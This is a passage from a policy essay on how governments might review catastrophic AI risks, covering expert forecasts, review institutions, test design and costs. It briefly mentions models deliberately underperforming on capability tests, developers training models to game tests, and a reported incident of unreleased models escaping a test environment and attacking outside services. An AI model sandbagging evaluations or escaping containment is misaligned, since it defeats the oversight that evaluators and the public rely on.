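Experts B and C differ by a factor of 100 only because they disagree about how fast engineers could restore the power. That question has little to do with AI, and people who run grids can help answer it. Reviewers could then use the Delphi technique, which Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend. In this technique, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds.

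If the experts still disagree, reviewers have to combine their estimates. The arithmetic mean adds the three probabilities and divides by three, which gives about 1 in 270 and an expected loss of $1.8 billion a year. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root, which gives about 1 in 2,200 and an expected loss of $230 million. The two methods respond very differently when one expert changes an answer:

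| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original three | $1.8 billion | $230 million |
| Expert A says 1 in 10 | $17 billion | $500 million |
| Expert C says 1 in 10 million | $1.8 billion | $50 million |
| Expert C says 1 in 2,000, after talking to grid engineers | $1.9 billion | $850 million |

The arithmetic mean makes sense if the three experts have different theories of how the world works and reviewers think each theory is equally likely to be right. There is then a one-in-three chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 100, and that possibility alone adds about $1.7 billion to the expected loss. But one alarmist expert can determine the result.

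The geometric mean makes sense if all three experts are estimating the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because it finds the middle of their estimates in terms of ratios. However, one expert's very low estimate can pull it down, and a single estimate of zero makes the result zero.

Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that arithmetic means mislead when estimates span several orders of magnitude, because a few high values pull the average above the risk that most of the estimates suggest. In the online discussion of the paper, Bates accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for arithmetic means. The choice between arithmetic and geometric means depends partly on the question. The geometric mean may be a good guess at the typical level of danger, but an expected loss has to include the less likely possibility that the danger is much greater.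 If the true probability were equally likely to be ten times the geometric mean or a tenth of it, the expected loss would be about five times what the geometric mean implies.

The arithmetic mean is therefore better justified for a cost–benefit calculation, provided reviewers have checked that the highest estimate isn't a mistake. They should also publish the individual estimates. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth about $920 million a year by one method and $116 million by the other, so officials could approve it at a cost of $50 million a year without deciding which method is right.

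### How well have people forecast AI catastrophe?

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, including specialists in particular dangers and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting near-term events. They spent months trying to persuade one another, mostly without success. By the end, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

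The tournament also included short-term questions, and by 2025 the organisers could check 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

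The results don't justify trusting the specialists more about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports pooling forecasts, but it was no more accurate than extending current trends.

A smaller follow-up brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. This gap comes from different views of how the world works, and more discussion apparently can't close it.

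Later studies covered smaller disasters and nearer dates. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three Delphi rounds in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May–June 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The table shows the experts' answers.

| Source | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 21.5% |
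| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, if AI progresses slowly | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same, if AI progresses rapidly by 2030 | 10% |

Superforecasters put the probability of the smaller event at 70%, slightly higher than experts did, while the public's median was 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. The two groups therefore seem to agree much more about serious AI accidents than the groups in 2022 did about extinction.

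The Delphi results need more caution. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 18 of the 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments add no new precautions. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. It isn't clear that the panel believed this, because the categories overlap. An AI-designed biological weapon, for instance, could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very high answers can raise, and describe them as a summary of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies.

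They did ask about a second future, in which practical precautions were in place. Five types of risk still had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, including dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Asking for both figures is good practice, because a single low probability might mean either that the danger is small or that the expert expects governments to deal with it.

The form of a question also matters a great deal. The tournament's organisers asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. When they gave people from the same sample examples of very low probabilities and asked for odds, the median fell to about 1 in 15 million. Professionals also make wording mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, an account of the organisers' expert panel, misdescribed a question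 about what other people would later judge, and the organisers corrected it after a critic objected.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should disregard estimates of extinction risk altogether. They start from the principle that a government must be able to justify restrictions on people's freedom. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

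One way to estimate the probability of a scenario is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in history resembles extinction by AI. Another is to reason from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones happen. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. The remaining option is personal judgement, but in 2022 a high estimate from an AI specialist (12%) was at least 100 times a low estimate from a superforecaster.

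Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's record can't show who is right about very rare events. They imagine two people who forecast events of every likelihood. One always gives the true probability, and the other does too, except that they never go below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Forecasters could therefore exaggerate rare dangers without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many do, because people who fear AI are more likely to forecast its risks.

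The thought experiment depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose instead that someone gave a 1% chance to each of 500 independent events whose true probability was 1 in 10,000. If the 1% were right, about five would happen, and the chance of none happening would be under 1%. In fact, probably none would happen, so the exaggeration would be fairly easy to spot. Reviewers would struggle to apply this test to AI, more because suitable questions are scarce than because the scoring is flawed.

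Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who run forecasting tournaments themselves, accept part of this criticism. They write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, uses its record on Ukraine to show how numbers can track a changing danger. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion.

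Another of Hickman's examples supports the case, probably unintentionally, because it contains an inconsistency that nobody could have found if the estimates had been given only in words. A sceptic puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in a million, but would raise it to 1 in 1,000 if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American grid for a day. The sceptic gives that attack a 1% chance. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a 1 in 1,000 risk already amounts to 1 in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total.

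Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and prefer policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* also disputes their view that governments can treat "speculative" risks as a separate, low-priority category.

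Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is persuasive against basing a law on one figure for the chance of extinction. It is much weaker against the blackout scenario, because utilities have records of long power cuts, security agencies have records of attacks on infrastructure, and testers can measure how much a model helps an attacker. They themselves think forecasts of specific AI milestones can be useful. A review could score the steps with some evidence, label the rest as judgement, and present the total as no more reliable than its weakest step.

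### When a scenario goes out of date

Estimates about AI can become obsolete within months. In April 2026 a model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. In December the institute reported that two newer models had compromised its hardest test network in every completed run, though the network had no active defenders. An expert who had estimated in March how much AI could help attackers would need to redo the estimate.

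Reviewers would learn very little by waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens. If they began by giving Experts A, B and C equal weight, 50 years without a major attack should lower the weight on Expert A's estimate of 1 in 100 only from 33% to about 24%. They need evidence about the separate steps in a scenario, such as test results, failed attacks and the time engineers take to restore power after ordinary faults.

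Experts could say in advance what would change their minds. Expert B might agree to double their estimate for the second step if a widely available model passed a particular test, and Expert C might raise theirs for the fourth if a grid company took more than a week to recover from a smaller attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a simpler check, in which the organisers repeated a question from summer 2025 to see how the panel's answers had changed. For fast-changing steps like the second, reviewers would probably have to ask the experts again after every major model release.

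## Who should run the review, and with what powers?

Asking experts to redo their estimates after every major model release would require a permanent staff. The institution that employs them would affect which dangers they look for, what they are allowed to see and whether anyone acts on their findings.

### Where to put it

OIRA, Livermore's choice, already deals with every department and can hold up their rules, so agencies have reason to cooperate with it. But it has a very small staff, who also approve the forms that agencies ask the public to fill in and coordinate federal statistics and privacy policy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025) counts 90 full-time posts in fiscal year 1981, 43 in 2015 and an estimated 58 in 2025, on a budget of about $16 million.

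OIRA completed 450 reviews of rules in 2025 and 554 in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. A staff directory from January 2025 listed about 21 people in the three branches that cover subjects such as health, transport and the environment. If they had done all the reviewing, each would have handled about 21 rules in 2025. The actual load was probably lower, because the directory listed a third of OIRA's staff under no branch. Rules from independent agencies now add to the load.

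Livermore wants the president to ask Congress for more money, since OIRA would otherwise have to take people off its ordinary work. The office spends an average of about $276,000 per post, so a team of 15 would cost roughly $4 million a year, a quarter of the present budget. Congress might refuse. It briefly cut off OIRA's funding in 1986, partly because some members wanted the office to spend more time on other duties.

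OIRA also checks that rules fit the president's policies, and a president who has promised faster AI development may not want the office to look for reasons to slow it. OIRA's power to review rules comes mainly from executive orders, so a later president could end a review created the same way.

A security agency would bring secure rooms, cleared staff and knowledge of what attackers are planning. In May 2026 the White House was considering whether intelligence and cyber officials should oversee the vetting of new models. Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that such reviewers would neglect concerns outside national security. They might well overlook the home energy agents, which could black out the country without any attacker. An agency that breaks into foreign computers may also prefer to keep a software flaw secret when the review should tell companies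 to fix it.

Independent commissions are less insulated from the White House than they used to be, because the president can now remove their members at will and OIRA reviews their significant rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) notes that nuclear regulators must submit even their guidance so that OIRA can decide whether it is significant. A commission that mainly wrote reports would have fewer rules to submit, but the president could still fire its members over an unwelcome finding.

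A body that served Congress, as the Government Accountability Office does, could criticise a department's inaction without White House approval. It couldn't give orders, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress may not give executive powers to an official it can remove. An international body could compare evidence from several countries, but few governments would let foreign inspectors examine an unreleased model with military uses.

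Dividing the work between two bodies looks more practical than giving it all to one. A body outside the White House could search for dangers and publish what it found, while OIRA pressed departments to respond. This would fail if nobody had to respond to the findings, as happened with the FAA's data on helicopters near Washington.

### What should start a review

A fixed calendar makes officials look for dangers even in years when nobody is demanding action. But if developers release models at random times, an annual review will reach each model an average of six months after its release, when the developer may be about to replace it.

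A capability threshold follows the technology more closely. For example, a review could begin when any model first completes a certain laboratory planning task. Such a threshold works only for dangers that somebody has thought to test for, and a model may score below its true ability because the testers used it badly or because it deliberately underperformed.

Incidents provide better evidence, but waiting for a serious one before starting a review would make the process reactive, which is the fault it is meant to correct. Near misses are a better trigger, if companies report them.

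Petitions let outsiders raise a danger that officials have missed. *Catastrophic Risk Review* notes that environmental groups often use petitions under the Endangered Species Act to draw attention to particular species. A review body could receive hundreds of petitions, some from companies hoping to burden a rival, so it would need to screen them quickly and give a short public reason for each rejection. It could search for risks generally in its scheduled reviews and use petitions and the other triggers for anything too urgent to wait.

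### Who should sit on it

Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. A review that excluded everyone with industry experience would lack expertise, but one that relied on company executives would have the same conflicts of interest as the president's science council.

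Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes with their own computers and stable funding. The non-profit METR already tests models before release, but it depends on developers for access and accepts computing credits from them. A government levy on all developers could fund testers without letting any company choose its own tester.

She also argues that other high-stakes industries don't leave companies to evaluate their own risks, and gives drug trials as an example. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion, since drug companies usually pay for and organise their own trials, but they can't write the rules for approval or make the final decision. Reviewers of AI could likewise let developers run some tests, as long as officials chose the tests and saw the raw results. Boeing's delegated approvals show the danger of leaving more than that to the company.

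Company engineers could give evidence and correct mistakes without voting on the findings. Many of the voting members could come from neighbouring fields. A grid engineer or a virologist knows how a disaster would unfold and is less likely to want a job at an AI company.

### What reviewers should be able to see

Testers can find out whether a model's safeguards work by using it as an ordinary customer would. To learn what a thief could do with the model, they need a version without those safeguards. They may also need the developer's records of how its staff use the model and what its monitors have detected.

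Giving reviewers a copy of the model would allow deeper tests but create another copy for someone to steal. Reviewers could avoid this risk by working on the developer's computers, but they would need a way to confirm that the model they test is the one the developer plans to release. Hatheway says that testers without a relationship with a developer often can't get full access. If access depends on an invitation, the developer may not invite a critical tester back, which is a good reason to make access a legal right.

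To answer the question about the energy agents, reviewers would need to know how many homes use each company's agent and how the agents respond to a change in price. Access to models would be of little help. Rival companies might refuse to share those figures with one another but agree to give them to the review in confidence.

### What to publish

The reviewers could normally publish each danger they find, along with their reasoning and recommendations, but withhold details that would help an attacker. For instance, they could report that a model helps novices with three of the five hardest steps in making a pathogen, but not say which three.

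Officials can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment, so someone else, such as a congressional committee with security clearances, should check what they withhold. Nobody can take back a published method, so reviewers who are unsure whether to publish one could withhold it and set a date to reconsider.

### Advice and the duty to reply

A review's findings could have four degrees of force: advice, a duty to reply in public, a default rule that applies unless someone overrules it, and a veto.

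Advice is the easiest to introduce because it needs no new legal power. OIRA's prompt letters were advisory, and an agency could ignore any it disliked.

Congress has gone further for transport accidents. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, when the NTSB, the accident investigation board, sends the Transportation Secretary a safety recommendation, the Secretary must answer in writing within 90 days. The Secretary must say whether the department intends to adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable for whatever it will adopt and reasons for whatever it refuses. The board publishes the recommendation and the answer in a free online database. For recommendations about airlines, the Secretary also reports to Congress every year on unfinished work and explains any missed deadlines.

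The NTSB had issued more than 14,900 recommendations by about 2019, to companies and states as well as federal agencies. ISHN's *NTSB closes 8 safety recommendations* says that recipients acted favourably on more than 80% of them. The aviation journalist Pimentel cites an FAA fact sheet saying that the FAA and the NTSB agree on a course of action about 80% of the time.

These rates don't show how much the duty to reply achieves. The board may avoid asking for things it expects agencies to refuse, and agencies might have made some of the changes anyway. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that many recommendations never take effect, and hundreds of others stay open for years while agencies debate whether the benefits justify the costs. An official can also accept a recommendation and then set a very slow timetable, so the annual report on missed deadlines may matter as much as the first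 reply.

Even so, this duty addresses Livermore's complaint about inaction unusually well, because a named official who does not act on a danger must publicly explain why within three months.

### Default rules and the bank stress tests

Under a default rule, a finding has a set consequence unless someone with authority overrules it. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses automatic consequences in its annual stress tests. It writes a scenario for a severe recession and estimates how much each large bank would lose in it. In this year's scenario for 32 banks, unemployment reaches 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39% (Federal Reserve, 2026).

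The results help determine how much capital a bank must have. Capital is money from shareholders and past profits that can absorb losses. In simplified form, a bank needs capital equal to 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer equal to the fall in its capital ratio during the test. For example, if a bank has $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets and its capital falls from 12% of them to 8.5% in the test, the buffer is 3.5 points, so the bank needs 8%, or $80 billion. If it has less, it faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

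The Federal Reserve doesn't have to say how likely the recession in its bank stress test is, and not needing such an estimate would be a great advantage in reviewing AI. But banks have money at stake in every detail of the test, which led to a dispute over how much of it they should see in advance.

Business groups sued in December 2024, and Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability* says they argued that the framework's secrecy broke the Administrative Procedure Act. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models and invite comments on its scenarios every year. National Mortgage News' *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* quotes Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, complaining of "limited transparency", large swings from year to year and the lack of a meaningful appeal. Her case is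 strong if a hidden error could force a bank to hold billions of dollars more in capital.

Governor Michael Barr dissented, warning in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, or hedge their losses only for the test. If the bank in the example reduced its projected fall from 3.5 points to 3 in this way, it could hold $5 billion less capital while becoming more likely to fail. Barr also expected banks to object only to the parts of a model that raised their requirements, so successive revisions would weaken the model. And if every bank relied on the same models, they could all miss the same danger.

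Barr calculated that three of the proposed model changes would have raised the banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Federal Reserve expected a change to its revenue model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted the offset would last.

Public comment has already slowed the process. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve kept the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could revise its models in response to comments. Bowman said the delay would let the Federal Reserve correct mistakes. Barr (2026) replied in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that the decision froze the buffers at outdated levels. The proposed 2026 scenarios had drawn only five comments, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*.

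*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' total capital fell by less in June's stress test than in any test since a reform in 2020. That isn't good evidence of gaming, because the result didn't affect the banks' capital buffers and Barr had already described the proposed scenario as fairly mild.

The Federal Reserve adopted the reforms on 30 September by six votes to one. The Fed will average two years of results from 2028 and expects this to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements, according to a Chinese news report, 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Barr was again the only dissenter. He had suggested separating capital requirements from the test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Banks would then have less reason to game the test, but a bad result would no longer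 have an automatic consequence.

Gaming a test would be easier for AI developers because they can train a model on it. Suppose a model helps with 10% of dangerous requests, and its developer teaches it to refuse the 500 requests in a published test. It might then score 0% on that test and still help with 8% of new requests. A review could publish the subjects it tests, the scoring method and the pass mark, but keep the questions secret until it retires them. A developer that failed could appeal to an independent examiner who was allowed to see the questions.

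Bank capital also has no real equivalent in AI. It absorbs losses from both bad mortgages and bad trades, but a precaution against pathogens does nothing to prevent a blackout, so a default rule for AI would have to be more specific. For example, if a model failed a biology test, the developer might have to delay its release for 60 days unless the Commerce Secretary published reasons for allowing it.

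### A veto

OIRA already has something close to a veto over significant rules. Ballotpedia's tables list about 4,300 completed reviews from 2017 to 2025 and show no rule formally returned to an agency. But OIRA cleared 486 of the 554 rules it reviewed in 2024 only after changes, some of which may have been small. A body with a veto over AI systems might also get most of what it wanted by negotiating, and the public might never learn what the two sides had agreed.

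A veto is most useful when a company is about to do something dangerous. It can't make a department write a rule for home energy agents, so it doesn't solve the problem of neglect. It could also cause delay and weaken a country's companies against foreign competitors.

Mistaken vetoes could be common if dangerous models were rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models are too dangerous to release, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. It would stop 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones. If reviewers gave the 67 failed models a second, independent test of the same accuracy, about 16 dangerous models and 2 safe ones would fail again. A temporary hold followed by a second test would therefore prevent most of the mistaken vetoes, although it would let about two more dangerous models through. The second test would help much less if it had the same flaw as the first.

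### An illustrative year

Suppose Congress created an independent review body with a legal right to information and gave officials 90 days to answer its recommendations. The table illustrates, with invented details, what would happen to the warning about home energy agents over one year.

| Month | The review | The energy agents |
|---|---|---|
| January | Collects petitions and records of near misses | A researcher warns that agents from several companies could switch on heating at once |
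| February | Screens 200 submissions, selects ten and publishes its reasons | The review selects the warning because no agency is responsible for it |
| March to May | Gathers data, tests models, and writes and scores scenarios | Companies supply figures in confidence; grid engineers estimate what jump in demand would cause a blackout |
| June and July | Publishes a draft and takes comments | One company shows that its agents already start at random times |
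| September | Sends final recommendations to named officials | The review asks the Energy Secretary to require random start times |
| December | Publishes the officials' replies | The Secretary agrees but says the department lacks the legal power |
| Next January | Reports refusals and missed deadlines to Congress | A committee considers a short bill |

The precaution in this example would be cheap. If two million homes each switched on a 3-kilowatt heater at once, demand would jump by 6 gigawatts, about the output of six large reactors. If the heaters started at random times over half an hour, demand would rise by 0.2 gigawatts a minute.

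A year would be too long for some dangers. The body could also start a 30-day review whenever a model crossed a capability threshold or a company reported a serious near miss, and could temporarily block the model's release if it failed a test.

### The options compared

| Choice | Option | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | OIRA | Influence over departments | Few staff; follows the president's priorities |
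| | Security agency | Secret intelligence and secure facilities | Narrow focus; little published |
| | Independent commission | Its own staff and expertise | President can remove its members |
| | Body serving Congress | Free to criticise inaction | Can't give orders |
| | International body | Evidence from several countries | Governments may withhold models |
| Trigger | Calendar | Regular search, even in quiet years | Can be months late |
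| | Capability threshold | Keeps pace with new models | Misses dangers that nobody tests for |
| | Incident | Real evidence | Harm may already have happened |
| | Petition | Outsiders can raise neglected dangers | Takes time to screen |
| Members | Company experts | Know the models best | Conflicts of interest |
| | Outside experts | More independent | May know less about the newest models |
| Access | By invitation | Needs no new law | Developer can exclude its critics |
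| | By legal right | Covers unwilling developers | Needs legislation and strong security |
| Openness | Publish tests in advance | Developers can find errors | Developers can train for the test |
| | Keep current questions secret | Harder to game | Harder to challenge a result |
| Force | Advice | Easy to start | Easy to ignore |
| | Duty to reply | Officials must explain inaction | They can still refuse or delay |
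| | Default rule | Consequence doesn't depend on a new decision | Strong reason to game the test |
| | Veto | Can stop a dangerous release | Mistakes are costly; can't start a neglected rule |

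## What would the review cost, and could it do harm?

A review that got energy companies to stagger their agents' start times would cost little and delay almost nobody. A review that could hold back frontier models might postpone new medicines, protect the largest developers from competition or help a foreign rival. Even a review that only gave advice could do harm if people trusted it too much.

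The review's direct expense is a weak objection to it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster innovation, wants Congress to give the federal AI testing centre at least $84 million a year. At $13 million per statistical life, preventing about seven deaths a year on average would justify that spending. NASA has spent about $150 million a year finding and tracking large asteroids, according to CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*. The larger losses would come from whatever the review slowed or stopped.

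### Delay

Suppose a new model would help researchers save 100,000 lives a year, and a review delayed that benefit by 30 days. About 8,200 more people would die because of the delay. To prevent as many expected deaths from an attack that would kill 10 million people, the delay would have to lower the probability of the attack by at least 0.08 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from a routine hold on every model, since most models would probably be harmless.

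The example probably overstates the loss. A drug discovered with AI still needs years of trials, so delaying the model by a month might not delay treatment by a full month. Officials could also let hospitals and laboratories use the model under supervision during the review.

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress considered the effects of delay, after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. It accepts that slower progress could slow economic growth and delay cures. But it argues that innovation as a whole need not slow down, because companies could move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or to applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This argument is weaker if the risky research would itself have produced much better tools for medicine.

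The think tank also worries that if governments are unprepared for a serious accident, public anger might lead to a crude law, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres. Such a law would postpone far more benefits than a 30-day hold. Even so, Fist and colleagues, who wrote the think tank's report, say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

### False alarms

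Suppose that 1 model in 100 is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 99 of the 990 safe ones. Only 9 of the 108 flagged models, about 8%, would be dangerous.

Officials might still be right to pause all 108, depending on how the cost of a pause compares with the cost of a miss, meaning the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model. Since 1 in 12 flagged models is dangerous, pausing a flagged model is worthwhile if a miss costs more than 12 times as much as a pause. One of the 892 models that pass the test is also dangerous, so pausing even these is worthwhile if a miss costs more than 892 times as much as a pause.

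Suppose a dangerous model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling the attack on 10 million people, which would be a $130 trillion loss. A miss then costs $130 billion on average, and the best policy depends on the cost of a pause:

| Cost of pausing one model | Cost of a miss compared with a pause | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 6.5 times | Release every model, even flagged ones |
| $500 million | 260 times | Pause only flagged models |
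| $100 million | 1,300 times | Pause every model |

The test affects the decision to pause only in the middle row, because a very expensive pause isn't justified even after a flag, and a very cheap one is worth imposing even after a pass.

These thresholds assume that a pause removes the whole danger. If it removed only half, they would double. They also depend on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows. If only 1 model in 1,000 were dangerous, fewer than 1% of flagged models would be dangerous, and missing a dangerous model would have to cost 112 times as much as a pause to justify pausing a flagged model. A short hold for a second test is easier to justify than a long one, mainly because it costs less.

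False alarms can also damage the review itself. If it flagged 11 safe models for every dangerous one, developers and officials might start to treat every flag as a nuisance.

### Costs that favour large companies

Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, opposed federal vetting when the White House was considering it in May. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) argues that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of approval much more easily than a start-up can. He notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. Licensing could also push developers to build similar products, because they would all design their models to meet the same requirements.

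The arithmetic supports him. If testing a model cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it on one test, while a company with $20 million would spend a quarter. California's revenue threshold of $500 million limits this problem, because the test would cost companies above it at most 1% of their revenue. But a company below the threshold might still build a dangerous model. The government could pay for small companies' tests, though 16 tests would use $80 million of the $84 million budget.

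A single federal review might help small companies if it replaced several state reviews. According to Siasat's *Trump adviser warns China closing AI gap, presses Congress for action*, members of Congress worried in January that differing state laws would favour large companies, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed.

Lyons also doubts that vetting would work. A drug's chemistry is fixed, whereas a model may respond to an almost endless variety of requests in ways that even its developer can't predict. He concludes that a certificate of safety would give "at most a false sense of security". That is a good argument against certifying a model as safe, but a test can still show that a model has a particular dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through growing a virus. That finding would be useful to officials even though nobody could rule out other dangers.

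He would rely on companies' concern for their reputations, backed by lawsuits. His example is Anthropic, which decided in April not to release its Mythos model to the public after finding how well the model could exploit software flaws. The company gave a small group of other firms access so that they could improve their defences, though no law required it to.

Events since May have made self-policing look less reliable. The Institute for Progress describes how, in July, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. But a review that began only when a company asked to release a model would have missed this too. The threat of a lawsuit also gives developers too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost trillions of dollars, because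 a court can't make a company pay more than it owns.

### Would restraint help China?

President Trump said on 13 September that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details. His former AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months (Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes Vice President JD Vance's fear that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has gone further on military AI, writing that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" and treating barriers in testing as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes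 Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

How much of the lead a review would use up depends on what developers may do while they wait. Suppose the lead is six months and each new American model waits 30 days for a review. If the developer keeps working on its next model during the review, every release comes 30 days late but the delay doesn't grow. If the developer has to stop work during each review and produces two models a year, it loses 60 days a year, and the lead is gone in three years. A hold on public release therefore puts the lead at much less risk than a hold on research.

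The government has also weakened its own argument. In *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, Kelly and Feng (2026) point out that the White House has approved sales of advanced chips to China, which needs them to develop AI. Feng also doubts that China would want to build a model that could destroy humanity. President Xi may be more open to restraint than Trump. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted their positions in September. But Trump and his advisers fear that China would promise restraint, break the promise and use the time to overtake the United States.

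The law professor John McGinnis made a broader version of this argument long before the current rivalry. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he wrote that holding AI back would "empower the worst nations on earth" because AI is so important to military power. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI’s Existential Threat* (2022), he added that regulators can't tell which research is dangerous, partly because the danger is neither imminent nor probable. He argued that an international rule wouldn't solve the problem because nobody could check whether a country was secretly doing forbidden research. He proposed subsidising AI that poses no existential threat and learning about the dangers from that work.

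The claim that the danger isn't imminent has become harder to defend. According to the Institute for Progress, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. McGinnis's own remedy also depends on someone distinguishing safe research from dangerous research so that the government knows what to subsidise, and a review could help with that. His point about verification is stronger. The Institute for Progress proposes prizes for verification technology and a data centre designed so that outsiders could check what was running in it, but these proposals show how much work remains.

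### Can managing risk be an advantage?

Jackson's work on frequent AI accidents suggests that a review could help a country compete. He compares the race to build advanced AI to a sprint, and the longer contest to benefit from it to a marathon. The winner of the sprint starts collecting benefits first, but it also starts paying for accidents and may still be in debt from building the AI.

In his illustration, the runner-up's accident costs are 5% lower than the winner's. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI brings each country $100 billion a year in benefits and the runner-up starts two years late:

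| Winner's accident costs per year | Winner's net benefit | Runner-up's net benefit | When the runner-up catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95 billion | $5 billion | $9.75 billion | About 4 years after the winner starts |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $52.5 billion | 42 years |
| $10 billion | $90 billion | $90.5 billion | 362 years |

Jackson's argument is therefore strong if accidents wipe out most of AI's benefits and weak if they remain minor. He accepts that managing risk matters less if accidents are less severe. The argument also depends on the runner-up eventually getting the technology. A country that could use an early lead to keep others from catching up would have little reason to worry about long-term competition.

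Still, many of the precautions he has in mind affect how people use AI, not how quickly developers build it. For example, a hospital that practises working without its AI systems does not reduce the country's lead over China. A review could recommend such precautions without holding back any model.

### Attention taken from present harms

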